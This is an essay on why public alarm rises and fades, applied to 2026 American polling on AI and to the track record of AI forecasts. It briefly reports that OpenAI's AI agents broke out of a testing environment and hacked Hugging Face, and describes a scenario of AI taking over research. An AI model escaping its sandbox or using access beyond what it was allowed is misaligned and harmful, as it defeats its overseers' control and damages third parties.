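The Gallup question measures salience, or how high an issue ranks among the things people think about. The political scientist John Mueller (1996) called it "something of a contest", because people have to pick the worst of many problems, so one issue can usually gain only if others lose. During the Second World War, Gallup often asked for the most important problem "other than winning the war", presumably because the war would otherwise have come first every time. Someone who names pollution one year and inflation the next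 may be just as worried about pollution as before.

This seems to have happened with the environment in the United States. Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* describes how the environment went from a limited concern to a nearly universal one, even though most Americans had turned their attention to other things. In 1995 Donella Meadows, lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, complained in *Environmentalism Isn't a Fad, but a Bedrock Story* that journalists discussed the environment only on Earth Day and then declared the issue dead. She predicted that it would "be hot again", and it later was, because of climate change.

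Attention can also fall because a problem gets smaller. According to *Up and Down with the Environment*, a study of political parties, party attention to the environment peaked in the late 1980s and early 1990s in almost all the countries studied, after disasters such as Chernobyl. Environmental conditions then improved, which made the issue less useful to parties. Acid rain is a similar case. Scott Alexander collected articles on his blog Slate Star Codex asking what had happened to it, and most credited cuts in emissions. Real conditions probably mattered more for these issues than Downs allowed. He thought growing boredom explained the cycle better.

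### Whether one worry crowds out another

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people can only worry about so much at once, so a new threat should make them less worried about old ones. The evidence for a limit on attention is stronger than the evidence for a limit on worry.

*Junk News Bubbles* (2020) presents a mathematical model in which issues compete for media attention. Issues in the model rise and fall even though all are equally important and no outside events affect them. Competition alone could therefore produce the ups and downs, but the model can't show how much of the real pattern competition explains.

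In early 2020, after huge bushfires in Australia, climate change seemed to have become a permanent news story, but Covid soon pushed it out of the news, according to an article on the Australian website ARRC (2013, later updated). Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British adults in 2019 and again in June 2020, and found that their concern about climate change had not fallen. One pandemic in one country is limited evidence, but it suggests that a threat can disappear from the headlines without people deciding it has become less serious.

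### Why technology panics keep starting again

Worries about what technology does to children follow a cycle. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) compares the researchers who study these worries to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to roll a boulder up the same hill for ever. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology, and politicians ask psychologists whether it is harmful. The psychologists have no general theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start almost from scratch. Before they can give a clear answer, the public has moved on to a newer technology.

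The Association for Psychological Science's *Technology in Context* recounts that some people in the 18th century feared "reading addiction" would lead the young to copy the risky behaviour in novels. Later generations worried about radio, television, video games and smartphones. In Orben's account, a panic usually ends because concern shifts to a newer technology, and rarely because of evidence. People can therefore lose interest in each device while remaining just as worried about technology in general.

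Familiarity may explain part of the shift. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that people who had personal experience of a technology were less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. It also notes that complaints about the printing press mostly date from when printing was new. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) notes that people once saw portable cameras as a threat to privacy but later accepted them, and suggests that some ethical worries about AI may fade in the same way.

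They may, but this would not show that the worries were mistaken. Generations grew up around cigarettes and felt little alarm, and cigarettes killed many of them anyway. The fear of cameras was also useful, because it helped inspire American privacy law. Orben mainly criticizes research for being slow and repetitive, and researchers can be slow to study real dangers as well as imaginary ones.

### The smoke-filled room

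In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let harmless white smoke into the room through a vent to see whether students would react differently when they were with other people. Katja Grace (2021), a founder of the research group AI Impacts, discusses the results in an essay on how groups respond to danger.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
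|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students |
| Three students, none of them actors | Three of eight groups (38%) |

Some groups stayed until the smoke made them cough. If each of the three students had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have done so in 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, of the groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap between 98% and the observed 38% is too large to attribute to chance.

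Students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

Latané and Darley concluded that the students used one another's behaviour to judge whether the smoke was dangerous. Each student tried to look calm while working out what to do, and the others took that calm as a sign of safety. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The students may instead have suspected a fire but been embarrassed to look frightened. The two explanations are hard to separate, because someone who wants to avoid embarrassment also has a motive to believe the smoke is steam.

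### The argument over fire alarms

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and that he could not remember an alarm that turned out to be for a real fire. He argued that people leave anyway because an alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going outside.

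Yudkowsky thought no event would do the same for AGI. Each advance would be ambiguous enough for people to tell one another that it looked fine, and even those closest to a breakthrough might not see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for 50 years, and two years later the brothers flew. Yudkowsky concluded that people waiting for an unmistakable sign would wait until it was too late, so they should act on the evidence they already had.

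Grace agreed that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but disagreed about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats even though smoke appeared and an alarm rang. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left readily when someone in an official vest told them to go. Grace thinks alarms help mostly by waking people who are asleep, or because someone in authority has already decided that everyone must leave. An alarm also gives a nervous person a good excuse to look around.

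Grace thinks people usually escape danger more gradually. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another person sniffs and wonders if it is smoke, and a third gets up to check. At each step people learn how worried the others are, and the group becomes either more alarmed or less. She gives the example of scientists' fears about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. A few people raised concerns about some experiments, and others disagreed. Without any single event having settled the matter for everyone, the argument led to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists agreed on safety rules.

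The process can also fail. Grace was once in a city square with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang nearby. They joked about bombs and changed the subject, while she stayed worried and quietly looked for news on her phone. Joking can let people raise a concern without looking afraid, but it also makes the concern easy for others to ignore.

### What the experiment can support

The experiment is good evidence that other people's calm affects how we interpret an ambiguous danger, and that we may not notice its influence. This is a reason to give less weight to colleagues' calm, especially if none of them has looked into the danger. They may also be keeping quiet because they fear raising a false alarm.

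This experiment alone doesn't establish Yudkowsky's conclusion about society. The students were strangers filling out a questionnaire, and they had only a few minutes. People have had years to argue about AI in public, and someone who thinks it is dangerous can easily find others who agree. One ally can make a large difference to a person who is afraid of standing out. Grace also notes that many people enjoy being worried, and that some fears become signs of political loyalty, so people can be embarrassed not to share them.

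The experiment also doesn't show that groups worry too little on average. There was no fire, so the students who stayed put were right, even if their reasoning was poor. Grace suggests that company may sometimes restrain people who would panic over nothing alone. To find out whether groups or individuals judge danger better, researchers would need to compare how both respond to real dangers and to false alarms, and this experiment included only a false alarm.

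Yudkowsky's advice to act before everyone agrees can still be sensible if the risk is above the cost-loss threshold. The case for acting then depends on the evidence about AI, and the experiment with students in a smoke-filled room adds little to that evidence.

### Accidents that change policy

Many people who worry about AI hope that a warning shot will make governments act before a greater harm occurs. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists 12 cases, mostly single events, that campaigners used to argue for controls on other technologies or kinds of research. The table shows some of them.

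| Event | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, US, 1979 | Too small to measure | Stricter safety rules, and no new American plants started for decades |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, Soviet Union, 1986 | About 30 deaths within three months, and a disputed estimate of 9,000 later deaths from cancer | Italians voted against nuclear power and their plants closed |
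| Exxon Valdez oil spill, Alaska, 1989 | Decades of damage to wildlife | A law that phased in double hulls for oil tankers |
| Mad cow disease in people, Britain, 1995 | Deaths | More opposition to genetically modified food in Europe |
| Tuskegee syphilis study, exposed in 1972 | American researchers left hundreds of Black men untreated for decades | A 1974 law that led to ethics boards for research on people |
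| Covid-19, which may have come from a laboratory, 2019 | Millions of deaths | No significant change in policy on virus research |

The amount of harm a disaster causes is a poor guide to how strongly people respond. Three Mile Island had lasting political effects even though nobody could measure any damage to health. Covid killed millions, but rules on virus research hardly changed. One likely reason is that everyone knew where the radiation at Three Mile Island had come from, whereas the origin of Covid is still disputed.

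An accident also seems to have more effect when policy is already moving in the same direction. American regulators were tightening nuclear safety rules before 1979, and companies had already cancelled many planned reactors. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, so diplomats already had a framework for the stronger Montreal Protocol that followed. AI Impacts nevertheless credits the discovery with both treaties.

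The response to an accident tends to address the accident itself more than the wider problem behind it. The Exxon Valdez spill led to safer tankers but apparently did little for climate policy. Sometimes the response concerns something only loosely related to the accident. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but British officials had assured people that beef was safe, which may have made later assurances about modified crops harder to believe. The cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997 could also have contributed to opposition to the crops, and AI Impacts does not separate the two effects.

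AI Impacts looked for events that campaigners had used, so we can't learn from its list how often accidents change policy. AI Impacts also warns that it studied some cases less thoroughly than others.

### The case against waiting for a wake-up call

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that campaigners on every side of AI policy rely too much on a future shock to win people over. He compares them to the French military planners of the 1930s. The rise of Nazi Germany was a clear warning, and France responded by hurrying to finish the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along the German border. In 1940 German forces went around the forts through the Ardennes.

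Leicht gives several reasons why a useful shock might never come. Near-misses rarely make national news, so if AI disasters become more likely without small ones happening first, the public may not notice the growing risk. Safeguards could make this worse by stopping amateurs who would have caused minor harm but not a determined group. Job losses may arrive as slightly fewer vacancies each year, and each year would then look normal because people's baseline would shift too.

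People might also not recognise that a shock involved AI. A cyberattack planned with AI might look like the work of skilled criminals, and investigators might not discover AI's role until the public had lost interest. Governments would then strengthen their computer defences but leave AI models alone. Or the first AI scandal could be minor, such as a fake video that causes a brief stock market panic, and lead to laws about fake videos. Leicht thinks politicians will form their views of AI during the first big shock, so a later, more relevant one would change less.

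Past cases support some of these arguments better than others. Covid shows that uncertainty about a cause can delay a response, and the tanker law shows how narrow a response can be. But Three Mile Island was close to a near-miss and was front-page news for weeks, so a near-miss can have a large effect if the public can see it happening.

The claim that there is only one chance looks weakest. Chernobyl turned many Europeans against nuclear power seven years after Three Mile Island, and Germany decided to close its remaining reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In medical research, a 1964 scandal over doctors who injected elderly patients with cancer cells without their consent led more hospitals to set up review committees, but national legislation came only after two further scandals in the early 1970s. The later shocks had more effect than the first, perhaps because people could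 see a pattern. AI may develop too quickly for governments to learn over several decades like this, but that wouldn't show that first impressions are permanent.

Leicht recommends that campaigners prepare by improving ways to trace AI's role in an attack and by allying with groups such as unions, which would become influential if jobs were the first big issue. Both steps would be useful even if the shock never came.

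### When silence lasts and when it breaks

Alarm is most likely to stay low when people have become familiar with a technology, because the worry itself has faded. Downs's cycle also predicts a long decline in interest, although it should settle above its original level and occasionally revive. If other news has only drawn attention away from an issue, attention can return as soon as that news ends or something new happens.

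Alarm can return most suddenly when people are waiting for one another to act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in 1978 with the example of a crowd deciding whether to riot, and the same reasoning applies to leaving a building. Suppose 100 people smell smoke. One will leave at once, another will leave after one person has gone, a third after two have gone, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other 99. Once the first person leaves, everyone else follows in turn. But if the second person waits for two people to go instead of one, the first person leaves and the other 99 stay.

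The two crowds are almost equally worried, but an observer would call one panicked and the other complacent. Predictions of what a crowd will do based on its average level of worry could therefore be badly wrong. A small event, such as a respected scientist speaking out, could have an enormous effect in one society and almost none in another.

Polls can help tell these explanations apart if they ask people how worried they are, which problem they think is most important, and how worried they think others are. If fewer people name an issue as the most important but just as many say it worries them, other news has probably displaced it. If worry has fallen too, people may have become used to the danger or have good reason to feel safer. If most people are worried but think that few others are, they may be waiting for one another, and the calm could end quickly.

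## Whether alarm about AI has faded

Surveys do not show that alarm about AI has faded. Americans became much more worried about it in 2023 and have stayed at least as worried since. Yet hardly any call it the country's most important problem, about half now use chatbots, and Congress has done little. How worried people say they are, how important they rank the issue, whether they use AI and what politicians do about it can each change without the others, so anyone who looks at only one could easily conclude that people have panicked or stopped caring.

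### From the pause letter to autumn 2026

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter that called for a six-month pause. In May the Center for AI Safety published its short statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it.

No major company paused, and the next two years were quieter. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Lawmakers kept working, though. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and in September 2025 California adopted a narrower law that requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans. Peters and Hogwood found that on older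 issues, too, governments often stayed active after public attention had peaked.

The alarm returned in 2026. Matt Shumer's essay spread in February. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). On 8 September Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. IT Brew's *AI threats and risk are changing how we see the technology* describes fears of an existential threat overtaking public debate. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance that advanced AI could kill humanity within a decade at more than 10%. The Irish Times pointed out that he had no data set to support the figure. Altman replied that the exact number was unclear, but that even 6% would be unacceptable.

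Amodei called for frontier AI development to slow down. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk also backed stronger safeguards, according to Khaleej Times' *Tech expert explains AI risk, what UAE residents should do* (2026). But Ram Bala, a professor at Santa Clara University, told IT Brew that the extinction warnings were overblown.

Competition explains the long inaction of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis better than the smoke-filled room does, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. The speed of this change does look like that room, where one person stands up and others follow, but all three men had signed a statement of the same fear in 2023, so each had known for three years that the others shared it. The summer's break-ins also gave them new evidence. The Irish Times adds the familiar, less flattering motive that strict rules favour established companies.

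### Worry jumped in 2023 and stayed high

The longest American survey series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports the results.

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
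| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021 but got almost the same result in 2022. Nearly all the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became popular and both of the 2023 warnings appeared, so we can't tell from the series how much of the increase the warnings caused. The changes since 2023 are small enough to be sampling error.

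The share of people in Pew's surveys who are concerned about AI hardly moved between 2023 and 2026. This counts against the view that people have lost their fear of AI, but it is consistent with a shifting baseline. AI systems became far more capable in that period, and if people compare them with the AI they have recently got used to, the change they notice would level off after a few years. Alternatively, Pew's question may be too coarse to detect growing alarm. Someone who was uneasy in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

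Survey questions about how strongly people feel, or about particular harms, suggest that worry about AI did grow. In December 2025, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports a Gallup finding that 27% of workers feared technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

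Quinnipiac University's polls show the largest recent rise in alarm. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

Worry did fade for a while in one series of surveys, by Gallup and Bentley University, in which attitudes toward AI improved for two years before souring in 2026. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults then thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. Gallup (2026) found that the change was especially large among young adults. People had used chatbots for two years without the disasters some had feared, so the earlier improvement could reflect either habituation or justified reassurance.

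The alarm of September 2026 had little effect on these figures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released three weeks after Coxon resigned, put the share expecting more harm than good at 53%, slightly below the March figure but within the margin of error. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in late September that AI was developing too fast. Mitchell's *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (2026) had reported in June, before the alarm, that Pew found 63% saying much the same. The two pollsters asked different questions, so this is only rough evidence of stability. Most Americans were apparently worried before Coxon's post appeared and reached a huge audience.

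This pattern is hard to reconcile with a large cry-wolf effect. If earlier warnings had made the public dismiss the danger, worry should have fallen when the predicted disasters did not happen. People may still have stopped trusting those who gave the warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But someone who distrusts Sam Altman can fear AI more because he runs a company that builds it.

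### How many people fear extinction

Answers to questions about extreme risks depend heavily on wording. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 38% said very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the combined 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair if any risk counts, but people can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely.

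In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% said the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI was high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that in Politico's poll of 13 to 15 September, which offered more answer choices, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The two polls suggest that around a third of Americans consider extinction a serious danger and that many others are uneasy about it. Each poll is a single reading, so they can't show whether the fear has grown.

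More familiar harms worry more people. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Quinnipiac also found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one, although the size of the gap varied with the wording. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% of people chose, while Ipsos made people choose between good and bad, and 57% chose bad and 42% chose good. Roser left out polls of volunteers recruited online because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew got 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel.

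### Worry in other countries

Outside the United States, opinion is more evenly divided. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, excitement and nervousness were nearly equal, and the same people often felt both. Ipsos says attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, which it attributes to ChatGPT. Pew's surveys of Americans also show a sudden shift followed by little change.

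On average, 50% of people across the 32 countries said that products and services using AI made them nervous. The average in the previous survey, described in Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, was 53%, but that survey covered 30 countries, so the small drop may not reflect a change in opinion. Britain is among the more anxious countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons were nervous and 29% excited.

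People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America. Ipsos found in its previous survey that excitement seemed to go with optimism about the economy. Regional differences matter for theories of fading alarm, because a worldwide average can stay level while anxiety rises in one region and falls in another.

### Few people call AI the top problem

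When Gallup asked Americans at the end of 2025 to name the country's most important problem, about 0.6% named the advancement of computers or technology, well below what forecasters had expected. The figure was below 1% from January to March 2026 (Gallup, 2026), 1% in April, below 1% from May to July, and 1% in August and September (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*).

These changes are too small to interpret. Gallup interviewed 1,200 people in July, and in a sample that size a rise from 0.6% to 1% means about five more people. The September interviews also began a week before Coxon resigned, so they may reflect only part of the reaction.

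In September, 30% of Americans named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation and 10% immigration. Gallup may have counted some people who worry about AI under another heading, such as unemployment. But only 1% named unemployment or jobs that month, so that heading can't include many of them. The environment, which many Americans say they care about, also got 1%.

Low salience is therefore poor evidence that alarm has faded. In Downs's cycle, public attention peaks before it declines, and on Gallup's measure attention to AI has never peaked. People seem to worry about AI the way they worry about pollution, as a real problem that is seldom the first one they think of. Politicians may see little reason to act on that kind of worry. In April 2026 only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI and data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections,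 according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

AI-related issues can look more important to voters when a poll lets them choose several issues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in November, but roughly nine in ten said the same about government corruption and the cost of living. When voters had to choose one issue, they chose the economy most often and the state of democracy next (CBS News, 2026). The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's pre-election list in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

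Opposition to data centres is also an imperfect measure of alarm about AI. In March 65% of Americans opposed having one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Someone could object to all three without fearing what AI might do.

### People use AI and worry about it

Pew found that 49% of Americans used chatbots at least occasionally in 2026, compared with 33% in 2024. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society. Even if all of that 16% used chatbots, another 33% of Americans used them without expecting AI to benefit society.

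We therefore can't infer from the growth in AI use that people have stopped worrying about it. Many people seem to judge AI's effect on themselves separately from its effect on everyone else. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 42% said it was good for society. A student may find a chatbot helpful for an essay and still fear that AI will leave fewer jobs for graduates.

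Young adults, who use AI the most, have become more worried about it, even though familiarity was expected to reduce such fear, as it may have done in earlier technology panics. Fox News found that voters under 30 were three times as likely as those aged 65 and over to use AI monthly, and that worry among the younger group rose by 13 points in two years, compared with seven for all voters. In Pew's surveys, concern among people over 30 mostly stopped rising after 2023, but it kept rising among younger adults until 55% were more concerned than excited.

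*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study that found a similar pattern across countries. People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". AI use may not be the cause, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways. Young Americans also have a reason to worry that is unrelated to how often they use chatbots, because most of their careers are ahead of them. Within each age group, the people who use AI most could still be the least worried.

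### What voters and politicians did

Most Americans want slower AI development, but far fewer want it to stop. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Politico's poll offered only a pause or no pause, and 48% chose the pause. One reason for the reluctance to stop, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), is that most people think the United States has to develop AI faster than China.

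People agreed even more about rules. Quinnipiac found that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

This produced little federal action. Members of both parties proposed bills, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, but Pointer reported in October that none of the measures was likely to advance soon. President Donald Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and argued that regulation would help China. Major AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for internal and external reviews. Rich supporters of the industry, including the investor Marc Andreessen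 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into the elections.

Voters had no obvious way to express their worry about AI in elections. The Associated Press and NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Data centres were easier to vote on because candidates took sides. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to their campaigns, and both won. But Trump was very unpopular that year, so we can't credit the issue with either victory.

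By November the evidence on attention was mixed. The election was mostly about other things, but two months after Coxon's resignation, most voters in the CBS exit polls still thought AI did more harm than good. In early December, company heads were still publishing proposals to pace AI development. Attention had lasted longer than the burst of coverage that usually follows a mass shooting, but the period is far too short to test Downs's cycle. A comparison with 2023, when worry outlasted the headlines and companies carried on as before, will be more useful.

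## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Researchers have tried for more than 70 years to predict how fast AI will improve. The best-known early predictions put human-level AI far too early. Recent forecasters who gave dates and probabilities have more often underestimated what AI would be able to do.

### Predictions from the 1950s and 1960s

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about 50 years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. Judging by the experiments with GPT-4.5, his date was about 25 years too early.

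Others expected much faster progress. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs, predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 29 years after that deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, thought researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Researchers had quickly built programs that could solve logic puzzles, and few people realised how much harder it would be to make programs see or hold a conversation.

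These predictions are famous because they were so wrong. Many of the founders' colleagues were more cautious. When the British researcher Donald Michie polled computer scientists in 1972, nearly all expected human-level machines to take at least 20 years, with answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts on topics ranging from nuclear war to AI test scores, and tried to change one another's minds. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on those.

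The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to four AI results before they happened. It is based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
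| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were linked, because the same advances in language models helped with every test. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. Even with the link, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Both groups probably underestimated the pace of AI, though bad luck could also explain the result. The tournament included other AI questions, so these four may overstate the error.

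The experts' advantage on AI may have come from general optimism about technology. They also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

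Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, but the no-change rule would have been useless for AI test scores. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but even the median did not beat trend extrapolation.

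Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with people's views about long-run risks, including human extinction. The test had few questions, on varied subjects, so it could have missed a modest relationship. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

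Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast AI progress over the following year. The 421 respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

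The research group Epoch AI compared their forecasts with what happened. The last column of the table shows the actual change as a percentage of the change they expected, so 100% would be a perfect forecast.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual change as a share of forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
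| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

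The respondents' forecasts were very accurate on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, many expected scores to climb quickly towards the maximum, as they often do once a test is mostly solved.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even though these respondents expected more from AI than most people did. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure; the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, while actual revenue grew nearly fivefold.

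By contrast, they overestimated public concern. Some thought that job losses and safety fears would make AI a leading political issue. The median respondent expected the share of people naming technology as the country's top problem to be about three times what it was.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to establish much. Respondents had to predict both what the models could do and how OpenAI would judge them.

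People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected such machines later, but were no more accurate overall. Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI if one thinks the tests measure most of what matters and the other does not.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the research group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. During 2027 OpenBrain's AI takes over programming, then AI research, and then becomes superintelligent. The authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. They presented the scenario as one plausible future, and Lifland's own median date for AI that could outperform the best programmers was 2030.

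Forecasters can use a scenario with dates to measure the pace of AI progress. If events roughly follow the scenario, they estimate the actual pace relative to its schedule, then stretch or compress the remaining dates to match. For example, a scenario published in April 2025 had a leading AI company reach a value of $500 billion that June, after two months. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so by this measure progress was about a third as fast as predicted.

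AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) combined several such measures and put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's 2027 events fall 21 to 33 months after its publication. At 65% of the pace, they would fall 32 to 51 months after it, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because the team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, it moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

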